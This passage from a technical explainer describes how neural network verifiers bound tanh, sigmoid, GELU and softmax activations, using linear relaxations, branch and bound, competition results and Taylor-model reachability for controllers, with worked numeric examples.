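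The same approach works for other curves once we know where they change between convex and concave. The control barrier functions of Vertovec and colleagues also require bounds on the slope of tanh, which is 1 - tanh²(z). This bell-shaped curve is concave between about -0.658 and 0.658 and convex outside that range.

### The example without splitting

In the example, both weighted sums are at least 0, so both neurons are on the concave side. An upper bound on y needs an upper line for tanh(2x) and a lower line for tanh(x), because y subtracts the latter. The lower line is the chord:

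tanh(x) ≥ 0.7616x.

For the upper line we can use the tangent to tanh(z) at z = 1, the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 2. With z = 2x, it gives

tanh(2x) ≤ 0.3416 + 0.8399x.

Subtracting the chord leaves

y ≤ 0.3416 + 0.0783x,

which is at most 0.420 for x between 0 and 1. This proves the specification y ≤ 0.5 in one step, where the interval method of the previous section needed five boxes.

The bound above rises with x, so it is largest at x = 1. A tangent that touches at z ≈ 1.063 gives a lower maximum. Its slope in x is also 0.7616, so the terms with x cancel and leave y ≤ 0.382 for every x.

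No other pair of lines improves on 0.382. The tangent touches tanh(2x) at x ≈ 0.532, so no upper line can be lower there, and no straight line below tanh(x) can rise above the chord of tanh(x). The remaining error of about 0.082 is the distance between tanh(x) and its chord at the same x.

If the specification were y ≤ 0.35, it would be true, but these lines could neither prove nor disprove it. With the midpoint tangent, the bound is highest at x = 1, where the network's output is only 0.202. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls such false counterexamples spurious. Unless the verifier finds a real input that violates the specification, it has to return "unknown" or split the query into smaller cases and try again.

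### Carrying the lines through many layers

In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it then replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is linear in the previous layer's outputs, so the program can collect the coefficients and repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain.

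Suppose the example has a second hidden layer that applies tanh again to h₁ = tanh(2x) and h₂ = tanh(x), and the output is tanh(h₁) - tanh(h₂). With a midpoint tangent for tanh(h₁) and a chord for tanh(h₂), the output is at most

0.0625 + 0.799h₁ - 0.843h₂.

Inserting the intervals for h₁ and h₂ at this point would give a bound of 0.833, because their link would be lost again. Replacing them by the lines from before, with the midpoint tangent for h₁, gives

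0.336 + 0.029x,

which is at most 0.365. Interval arithmetic alone gives 0.746, and the true maximum is about 0.218.

Once only inputs remain, the expression is a linear function A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ + c. If each input may differ by at most ε from its value in x̄, this function is at most its value at x̄ plus ε · (|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|).

Drawing a neuron's lines requires the interval of its weighted sum. The program computes this interval by treating the neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. For m layers of n neurons each, CROWN's running time therefore grows like m²n³, which is polynomial, unlike that of the grids in the previous section. On a tanh network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the standard MNIST data set of handwritten digits, Zhang, Weng and colleagues certified an average change of about 0.012 in every pixel, in under two seconds per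 image.

However, errors accumulate from layer to layer. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that the intervals become looser in later layers, and that lines drawn over wider intervals enclose the curve less tightly.

DeepPoly, published in 2019, uses the same backward substitution. According to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025), DeepPoly stores two numbers and two linear bounds for each neuron and can handle any nonlinear function that has linear bounds.

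### Zonotopes

Zonotope methods instead work forwards through the network, writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise variables that can each take any value between -1 and 1. In the example, x is 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Because both neurons depend on the same e₁, the method keeps part of the link between them that interval arithmetic loses.

A zonotope method approximates each activation function by a multiple of its input z plus a constant, and adds a new noise variable for the error. The bound on this error is the same for every z in the interval, so the upper and lower lines must be parallel. The tool DeepZ takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends of the interval and draws a line with this slope through each end. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this avoids searching for tangent points.

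Requiring parallel lines makes the bounds looser. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that CROWN and DeepPoly got tighter results than DeepZ by choosing the two lines independently. The example shows how large the difference can be:

| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.964 |
| Parallel lines, DeepZ's slopes | 0.823 |
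| Parallel lines, slope of the chord | 0.485 |
| Chord and midpoint tangent | 0.420 |
| Chord and best tangent | 0.382 |
| True maximum | 0.3003 |

### Why the closest lines are not always the best

Many verifiers choose the lines that leave the smallest area between them. On the concave side, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint. This tangent leaves the smallest area because the area under a line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, and no upper line can pass below the curve there.

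In the example, the midpoint tangent gives the smallest area but a final bound of 0.420, while the tangent at 1.063 gives a bound of 0.382. This is possible because the area depends only on one neuron, whereas the final bound also depends on the rest of the network, in this case on the slope of the line that y subtracts.

The choice of lines can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons, where the property to prove is that the difference between two outputs stays positive. The lines that enclose the smallest area give a lower bound of -0.079 on this difference, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the interval lie much further from the curve, but they give a bound of 0.177, which proves the property.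 A search over all tangents gives 0.307.

α-CROWN performs such a search on large networks. It treats the slope of each adjustable line as a parameter and improves all of them together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that tightens the final bound. After each step it moves any slope that has left its permitted range back inside, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Every permitted slope gives a correct bound, so the program can stop at any time. In the example, the only choice that matters for the upper bound is the tangent to tanh(2x), and the search would move its touching point from 1 towards 1.063.

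Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, make this search possible for almost any activation f. For a slope m, they shift the line mz upwards until it lies above the curve. The required shift is

b(m) = the maximum of f(z) - mz for z between l and u.

For tanh, the maximum is either at an end of the interval or at a point where tanh(z) = ±√(1 - m), so the program only has to compare a few values. With m = 0.381 on the interval from 0 to 2, the shift is 0.382, which is the best bound from the example.

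They compared their method, SLiR, with α-CROWN on a sigmoid and a tanh network, each with six layers of 500 neurons. The task was to prove that changing every pixel of an MNIST image by up to 8/255 cannot change the classification. The table shows how many of 100 images each method verified, and the total time:

| Network and method | With the starting lines | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, α-CROWN | 27 in 16 s | 33 in 3,185 s |
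| Sigmoid, SLiR | 29 in 205 s | 33 in 4,966 s |
| tanh, α-CROWN | 10 in 19 s | 20 in 3,579 s |
| tanh, SLiR | 16 in 201 s | 21 in 4,953 s |

Optimisation doubled the number of images α-CROWN verified on the tanh network, but took almost 200 times as long. SLiR's better starting lines made little difference after optimisation, and both methods left most images unverified.

### What "provably tightest" means

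Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a set of lines tightest for a network if no other set raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound of any output. With several hidden layers, finding them is a non-convex optimisation problem, so gradient descent can get stuck on lines that aren't the tightest. They therefore propose a simple rule that the upper line must meet the curve at the right end of the interval and the lower line at the left end, so that neither line widens the range of the neuron's output.

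They prove that this rule gives the tightest lines under two conditions. Each input's weights to the first layer must all have the same sign, and all later weights must be nonnegative. But interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of each output of such a network, because every neuron reaches its maximum at the same corner of the input box, and evaluating the network there gives the maximum output. The theorem therefore covers only networks whose individual output ranges can be found without lines.

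The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 251% in the certified bounds, the largest changes to the input for which a tool proves robustness. But the table with this number lists standard deviations across images, not averages. It also lists averages for sigmoid networks with nonnegative weights, and these rose by 2% to 96%.

Among ordinary networks with weights of both signs, the rule gave higher averages than three older rules on all 11 convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. But on all nine fully connected networks, its averages were 5% to 12% lower than those of two of the older rules. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that only experiments can show which rule works best for fully connected networks of this kind.

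### GELU, SiLU and products

GELU and SiLU are not S-shaped, but chords and tangents still work on each piece. GELU is convex between -√2 and √2 and concave outside, as *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) explains in deriving its bounds. Between -1 and 1, for example, the chord gives

GELU(z) ≤ 0.3413 + 0.5z,

and the tangent at zero gives GELU(z) ≥ 0.5z. SiLU has the same shape but changes curvature at about ±2.40.

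A program could also bound SiLU's two factors, z and sigmoid(z), separately and multiply the bounds, but this ignores that both factors depend on the same z. For z between -1 and 1, sigmoid(z) lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so interval arithmetic puts the product between -0.731 and 0.731, although its true minimum is -0.269. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network*, call this the dependency problem and avoid it by deriving bounds for SiLU and GELU as whole functions.

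Kern and colleagues' comparison suggests that this matters in practice. For functions without hand-made lines, such as SiLU, α-CROWN breaks the formula into simpler operations. On a convolutional network with SiLU activations, it verified 47 of 100 images after optimisation, while SLiR verified 76. An attack had found counterexamples or misclassifications for 14 images, so no verifier could have proved more than 86. The gap was smaller with GELU, for which α-CROWN has its own lines. There, α-CROWN verified 70 images and SLiR verified 75.

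Some products have two different factors. For numbers x and y with x between a and b and y between c and d, neither x - a nor y - c can be negative. Multiplying these differences gives

xy ≥ cx + ay - ac.

Using b - x and d - y instead gives

xy ≥ dx + by - bd.

Two upper bounds follow in the same way. In three dimensions, each bound is a plane above or below the surface of the product. The two lower planes leave the same volume between themselves and the surface, so neither is better by that measure. Shi and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the two, which is also a correct bound, and optimize the weight by gradient descent.

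### Softmax and attention

An attention layer contains two matrix products with a softmax between them (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). The first product computes a score for each token, which is a piece of the input such as a word or part of an image. The softmax turns these scores into shares, and the second product averages the tokens' values using the shares as weights.

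*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given an interval for each token's score and a fixed coefficient for each token, it finds the lowest possible average of the coefficients, weighted by their softmax shares. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient. The average is therefore lowest when the tokens with small coefficients have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so the verifier checks K + 1 cases for K tokens instead of 2ᴷ.

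Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and scores between 0 and 1. Each exponential is then between 1 and e, and the four candidates are

- all scores low: (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1,
- one high: (0 + 1 + 2)/(e + 2) ≈ 0.636,
- two high: (0 + e + 2)/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.733,
- all high: 1 again.

The exact minimum is 0.636. Bounding each share separately would give only 0.466, because the shares would no longer have to add up to 1.

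Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small attention networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 tokens and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images that they could verify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In other tests on small attention blocks, the method was better than α-CROWN in some settings and worse in others, but it took less than a tenth of a second per query, while α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds.

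The solution is exact only if each score can vary independently within its interval. In a real network the scores depend on the same input, so the worst combination of scores may never occur. The experiments used a single attention block, whereas language models stack dozens.

### Bounding several neurons together

Lines that enclose each neuron separately can't prove a bound below 0.382 in the example. A joint bound is a linear inequality that involves several neurons at once, such as

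h₁ - h₂ ≤ 0.3004.

The best possible joint bounds describe the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing every combination of x, h₁ and h₂ that the network can produce. A linear function has the same maximum on a convex hull as on the original points, so the hull gives the exact maximum of y. But in this case, finding the hull is as hard as answering the query.

Practical tools therefore approximate the hull for small groups of neurons. *PRIMA* (2021) cuts each sigmoid or tanh curve in two, encloses each piece between lines, and builds the joint bounds from these pieces. *WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) replaces the curve with simpler functions made of two straight pieces. It was on average 400 times faster than PRIMA's construction and 150 times more precise by the paper's own measure. It can handle up to eight inputs in ten seconds.

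The number of completed proofs grew by a much smaller factor. On a benchmark of 100 samples, separate bounds verified fewer than 10, while WraAct verified more than 40 and up to 20 more than PRIMA. On networks with about 22,000 neurons, WraAct took less than a minute per sample. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reduces the computation in another way, by bounding only a small selection of neurons jointly.

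Mao et al. prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even joint bounds can't settle every query on their own. This is because, in a network with several hidden layers, the hull of one layer contains combinations of neuron values that no input produces, and the next layer's bounds have to allow for them. Mao et al. also show that adding specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, or dividing the input region into smaller parts, gets around this limit.

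## How do verifiers refine their bounds until they reach an answer?

Straight lines fit a curve more closely over a short interval than over a long one. So when linear relaxation can neither prove nor disprove a property, a verifier can split the query into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. This method, called branch and bound, settles many queries that a single pass cannot. For sigmoid and tanh networks, however, no fixed number of pieces is enough for every query.

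### Bound, test, split, repeat

The verifier keeps a list of pieces that it has not settled yet. At first the list contains only the whole query. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Take a piece from the list and compute a bound on the output there.
2. If the bound satisfies the specification, drop the piece.
3. If not, run the network on some inputs from the piece. If one of them violates the specification, stop and report it.
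4. If none does, split the piece in two and put both parts on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds for every allowed input.

For the example network, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) with x between 0 and 1, dReal's version of this loop needed five pieces to prove y ≤ 0.5, while straight lines need only one. For the stricter limit of 0.32, a single split at x = 0.5 is enough:

| Piece | Line below tanh(x) | Where the tangent touches tanh(2x) | Upper bound on y |
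|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.762x | x ≈ 0.532 | 0.382 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.924x | x ≈ 0.468 | 0.301 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.163 + 0.599x | x ≈ 0.605 | 0.312 |

Splitting cannot prove y ≤ 0.3, because the true maximum is about 0.30028. The loop ends here when the verifier finds an input where y exceeds 0.3. Many verifiers search for such an input by gradient descent, this time adjusting the input instead of the slopes of the lines. Starting at x = 0.5, where y is about 0.2995, the search reaches x ≈ 0.531, where y is above 0.3.

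Splitting works better with lines than with the grid from the section on small errors. Halving a piece halves the grid's error, but it reduces the gap between tanh and its chord to about a quarter. The number of pieces needed therefore grows like 1/√margin instead of 1/margin. For the limit 0.3003, the grid needed about 59,000 cells, but 76 equal pieces are enough with the best lines on each piece. Branch and bound needs even fewer because it splits only the pieces whose bound is too high.

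This advantage does not help much when many inputs can vary. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split the interval of a neuron's weighted sum z at a point p, so that one piece has z ≤ p and the other has z ≥ p. They then draw new bounding lines for the neuron over each shorter interval.

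The choice of which neuron to split matters. In the example, the first neuron's weighted sum is 2x and the second's is x, so splitting the first at 1 divides the inputs in the same way as splitting the second at 0.5. But if the verifier saves time by redrawing only the split neuron's lines, splitting the second neuron gives the bounds 0.301 and 0.312, as before, while splitting the first gives 0.381 and 0.382. This is because the excess over the true maximum comes entirely from the chord below tanh(x), which doesn't change when the first neuron is split.

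The verifier also has to use the condition z ≤ p when it computes the bound. The method β-CROWN does this with Lagrange multipliers. In the piece where 2x ≤ 1, the number 1 - 2x is never negative, so adding a positive multiple of it to an upper bound gives another correct upper bound. The midpoint tangent from the previous section gave

y ≤ 0.3416 + 0.0783x,

which reaches 0.420 at x = 1. Adding 0.0392 · (1 - 2x) cancels the terms with x, up to rounding, and leaves y ≤ 0.381. The program can search for a good multiplier by gradient descent, just as it searches for good slopes.

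### Why a tanh neuron is never finished

A ReLU neuron needs only one split, at zero, to leave no error on either side. Splitting every neuron produces at most the 2ⁿ on-off patterns from the opening section, and a linear program settles each one. PyRAT's developers therefore describe their zonotope-based verifier as complete for ReLU networks in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

Splitting a tanh neuron's input range reduces the error but never removes it, because no part of the curve is straight. Between 0 and 1, the largest gap between tanh and its chord is about 0.082. After a split at 0.5, the largest gaps in the two halves are about 0.014 and 0.023. The program can keep splitting the same neuron, so no finite list of cases would settle every query.

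If the margin is positive, a loop that splits inputs still always ends, provided it cuts the widest side of the box each time. In a narrow box, every neuron's interval is also narrow, so the bounds are close to the true outputs. The loop then ends for the same reason as the halving procedure from the section on small errors, and only a tie can keep it running forever.

Splitting neurons requires more care. In the example, if a verifier kept splitting the first neuron and never redrew the chord of the second, its upper bound on y would stay at 0.382. It could never prove y ≤ 0.35, even though that property holds with a margin of about 0.05. To be sure of finishing, a verifier must eventually return to every neuron whose bounding lines still leave an error, and its bounds must take all the splits into account together.

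In practice, a time limit usually ends the loop first. Shi and colleagues write that their method, GenBaB, stops when no pieces are left or time runs out.

### From abstract networks to branch and bound

The first verifiers for sigmoid networks refined a simplified copy of the network. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced the network with an abstract one that HySAT, a solver for arithmetic constraints, could handle. If the abstract network is safe, so is the original. If the abstract network has a counterexample that is spurious, meaning it does not hold in the original, the program makes the abstraction more precise and tries again. They also used spurious counterexamples to correct the network's misbehaviour automatically. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their paper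 the "seminal contribution" to the field.

Later solvers did not use the abstract network. iSAT3, from the same line of work as HySAT, accepts the sigmoid's equation directly and narrows the intervals of the variables, much as dReal does. Incremental linearization, another technique, starts with a few straight lines around the curve and adds more wherever a proposed solution lies off the curve.

Suppose the limit in the example is 0.31. The lines over the whole interval allow the values

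x = 0.532, h₁ = 0.787, h₂ = 0.405,

which give y = 0.382. But tanh(0.532) is about 0.487, not 0.405, so this counterexample is spurious, and the error lies in h₂. Replacing the chord of tanh(x) by two chords that meet at x = 0.532 excludes it. The new bounds are about 0.305 and 0.307, which proves the limit of 0.31 with one split. Splitting in the middle left a bound of 0.312, which is slightly too high. A spurious counterexample can therefore show the program both which neuron to split and where.

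VeriNet and Marabou brought such refinement to larger sigmoid networks. Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio published VeriNet in 2020. It uses branch and bound on sigmoid and tanh networks and relies on a commercial solver for linear programs. In 2022, Haoze Wu and colleagues added counterexample-guided refinement for sigmoids to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, extends branch and bound to GELU, sine, products and most other functions in common networks. It is now part of α,β-CROWN. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* also applies abstraction to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

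### How GenBaB chooses a neuron and a split point

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, begins with ordinary linear relaxation and starts splitting only if that fails. It then has to choose one neuron to split out of hundreds or thousands. Computing the bound after every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it instead.

For each candidate neuron, GenBaB draws the new lines that a split would allow and carries the output's bound back to that neuron, which gives a linear expression in the neuron's weighted sum. The first pass already produced linear upper and lower bounds on this sum in terms of the network's inputs. GenBaB stored these bounds, so it can insert them into the expression and skip the layers between the neuron and the inputs. It thus estimates the output's new bound on each side of the split, and uses these estimates to choose which neuron to split.

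BaBSR, an older rule designed for ReLU networks, stops one layer before the candidate neuron and drops the remaining linear terms, which makes it faster but less accurate.

The second choice is where to split. The middle of the interval is often a poor place to split a curve that bends mostly at one end. For tanh between 0 and 4, with a chord as the lower bound and the tangent at the midpoint as the upper bound, the area between the two lines is about 1.86. Splitting at 2 reduces the total area to 0.59, and splitting at about 1.3 reduces it to 0.34, because tanh bends mostly between 0 and 2 and is almost flat after that.

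Before verification, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises this total area for each of many combinations of interval ends, and stores the results in a table. During verification it looks up the closest entry, and splits the interval in the middle if the table has no valid point. Preparing the table, which is done once per network, took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 seconds for a tanh network and 746 seconds for a vision transformer.

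### What splitting adds in experiments

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they tried to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 cannot change the classification. They removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack found a violation, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

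The table shows how many of 100 images each version verified. "4 × 500" means four layers of 500 neurons. Basic splitting uses a generalised BaBSR and always splits in the middle.

| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
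| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

For sigmoid and tanh, nearly all of GenBaB's advantage over basic splitting came from choosing better neurons to split. On the smallest sigmoid network, the new rule for choosing neurons raised the number of verified images from 34 to 57, and the table of split points added one more. Split points mattered more for GELU, where the new rule raised the number from 64 to 74 and the table raised it to 82.

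Splitting helped less on the larger networks. On the six-layer tanh network, 90 of the 100 images still had neither a proof nor a counterexample after five minutes each.

The gains were also smaller on some older networks for handwritten digits. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of verified images from 62 to 71, while VeriNet and Marabou each verified 65. On a tanh network of the same size, splitting left the number unchanged at 65. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

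For a sigmoid network with nine layers, Marabou's developers reported 96 verified images out of 100. Attacks show that at most 92 are verifiable, so at least four of those results must be wrong.

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. On four small ones, α,β-CROWN verified between 1 and 11 images without splitting, and GenBaB verified between 49 and 72. Most of this gain came from splitting the ReLU neurons that these transformers also contain, since splitting only those neurons verified between 47 and 70 images. Splitting the smooth operations (exponentials, divisions and products) as well added only one or two images per network.

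Another test used a network that plans the output of power plants. Each query includes the physical equations of the power grid, which contain sines, sigmoids and squares. An attack found a violation for one of the 23 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without splitting, and GenBaB proved all 22.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

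Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, and Vibecheck settled 3,108.

Most of these queries are about ReLU networks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe consists of plain sigmoid or tanh networks, but several include smooth functions or transformers. The table shows how many queries the four best tools settled, either with a proof or with a counterexample:

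| Benchmark | Average time limit | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 300 s | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| nn4sys | 111 s | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| ml4acopf | 600 s | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| cGAN | 1,029 s | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| ViT | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

The first three benchmarks combine ReLU with sigmoid:

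- dist_shift asks whether a digit classifier stays correct when a second network shears the image.
- nn4sys contains networks for databases and video streaming.
- ml4acopf is a larger version of the power plant test.

In cGAN, one network generates an image of a car at a given distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. Some of the cGAN networks are vision transformers.

A simpler entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because it never splits. It searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It settled 61 queries on dist_shift, 26 on nn4sys and 17 on ml4acopf. Part of the gap between SuperSimple and the four best tools may be due to hardware, since they used a graphics processor and it did not.

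The transformers in the ViT benchmark were the hardest of the five for the leading tools. Its two networks have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately kept the networks small and replaced layer normalization, a standard transformer operation, with a simpler one. It also removed most images that were easy to verify or to attack. α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 queries.

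Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and got the top score on this benchmark. But Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal wrong answers, because it contains few or no violated properties. ACT also lost points for incorrect or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's 123 is a safer measure of what verifiers can prove here.

Verification can become much faster, as it has for ReLU networks. The first attempts to verify the aircraft networks from the opening section took between seconds and days per query, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

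### How far is this from a language model?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and ReLU activations. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a query is. The best tools settled all but one of the 21 queries in cGAN, although its networks have up to 68 million parameters. Only five inputs vary in these queries, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly. The networks in the ViT benchmark are roughly a thousand times smaller than the largest in cGAN, but 3,072 inputs vary and many queries remain open.

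*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the internal representation of a text in GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, can change the predicted next token. The results are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling contradicted none of the results, but some could still be wrong. At one tolerance, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered the reported success rate from 54% to 40%.

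Current language models are much larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than two million times as many as the larger transformer in the ViT benchmark, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. Language models also take longer inputs, which may contain many thousands of tokens, whereas the benchmark's transformers divide each image into at most 16 patches.

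## How are tanh controllers verified inside a feedback loop?

Many tanh and sigmoid networks are small controllers. They take the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed, and output a command that changes this state. The new state becomes the network's next input, so a proof has to cover the network and the physical system (the plant) together over many steps. The exact set of states the loop can reach can rarely be computed, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. The main difficulty is that small errors in these sets can grow with each step.

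### Why errors grow in a loop

Take a loop whose state is a single number x. In each step, a controller with one tanh neuron subtracts half of tanh(x):

new x = x - 0.5 · tanh(x).

Suppose x starts between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms contain the same x, so its upper bound on the new x is 0.6 - 0.5 · tanh(0.4), which no starting value reaches. The next step starts from an interval that is already too wide:

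| Step | Width of the true range | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.605 |

The true range shrinks, but the computed one grows, and after three steps it is 18 times too wide.

A good verifier for the network alone is not enough to verify the feedback loop. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow\*, a tool that encloses the motion of physical systems. At each step, α,β-CROWN passed on only the range of possible commands, so the combination lost track of which command went with which state. It settled 2 of 29 pairs of plant and network.

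### Turning a network into differential equations

Flow\* and similar tools accept polynomial differential equations. Verisig, which Ivanov and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore translates the whole network into such equations. It uses the fact that the sigmoid's slope is sigmoid · (1 - sigmoid).

For a neuron with weighted sum x, let g(t) = sigmoid(t · x), where t is an artificial time unrelated to the plant's. Then

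- g(0) = sigmoid(0) = 1/2,
- dg/dt = x · g · (1 - g),
- g(1) = sigmoid(x).

A tool that starts g at 1/2 and follows the differential equation until t = 1 arrives at the neuron's output. The equation contains only products and differences, and no exponential. For tanh, the function h(t) = tanh(t · x) starts at 0 and satisfies

dh/dt = x · (1 - h²).

The example network from earlier sections, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x), becomes two equations, da/dt = 2x · (1 - a²) and db/dt = x · (1 - b²). Both a and b start at 0, and the output is a - b at t = 1.

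A deeper network needs one such run per hidden layer. At t = 1, the program computes the next layer's weighted sums from the current outputs, resets the clock and the neurons, and starts again. With N neurons per layer, this takes 2N main variables, one for each neuron's output and one for its weighted sum. The result is a hybrid system, meaning one that alternates between differential equations and sudden changes. Many plants are hybrid systems too, so one tool can handle the whole loop.

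Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the opposite one. Its position p and velocity v change as follows:

- new p = p + v,
- new v = v + 0.0015u - 0.0025 · cos(3p).

The command u comes from a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The car starts at rest between -0.6 and -0.4, and it has to reach the top with a reward of at least 90, which rules out accelerating too hard for too long. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 intervals. Verisig and Flow\* proved the property for 12 of them, with the car reaching the top in at most 112 steps. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed on the last interval, and a simulation from -0.6 ended with a reward of 88, so the property is false there.

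### Why the exponential is still a problem

The translation removes the exponential from the formulas but not from their solutions, because the exponential function solves a polynomial differential equation, dw/dt = w with w(0) = 1. An exact method for polynomial differential equations would therefore have to handle exp.

The translation turns a query about a network into a reachability query about a nonlinear hybrid system, a larger class of problems that is undecidable in general. Flow\* only encloses the solutions, and it may end without an answer if the enclosure is too wide. dReach gives the same δ guarantee as dReal, but Ivanov and colleagues chose Flow\* because it could handle larger networks, with up to a few hundred neurons per layer.

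### Taylor models

Flow\* encloses solutions with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function consists of a polynomial and an error interval that always contains the difference between the function and the polynomial.

For example, take tanh between 0.4 and 0.6, and write x = 0.5 + s, with s between -0.1 and 0.1. The value and the first two derivatives of tanh at 0.5 give the polynomial, and a bound on the third derivative gives the error:

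tanh(x) = 0.46212 + 0.78645s - 0.36343s² ± 0.00017.

Inserting this into the loop gives

new x = 0.26894 + 0.60678s + 0.18172s² ± 0.00009.

The two terms of the loop now depend on the same s, so they partly cancel. The computed range for the new x is 0.2099 to 0.3316, and the true range is 0.2100 to 0.3315. Interval arithmetic gave a wider range, 0.131 to 0.411.

In the next step, the program inserts this polynomial into a new Taylor model of tanh. The variable s still stands for the starting state, so the program tracks how later states depend on it. The same works for the plant, because Flow\* can compute Taylor models for the solutions of differential equations.

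When there are several state variables, Taylor models also reduce the wrapping effect, the error that builds up when a method encloses the possible states in an upright box at every step. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. If the possible states form an upright square, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true states are back where they started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square. A Taylor model stores the rotated coordinates as polynomials in the starting values, so after eight steps it gives the original square again, apart from rounding.

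### Keeping the error interval small

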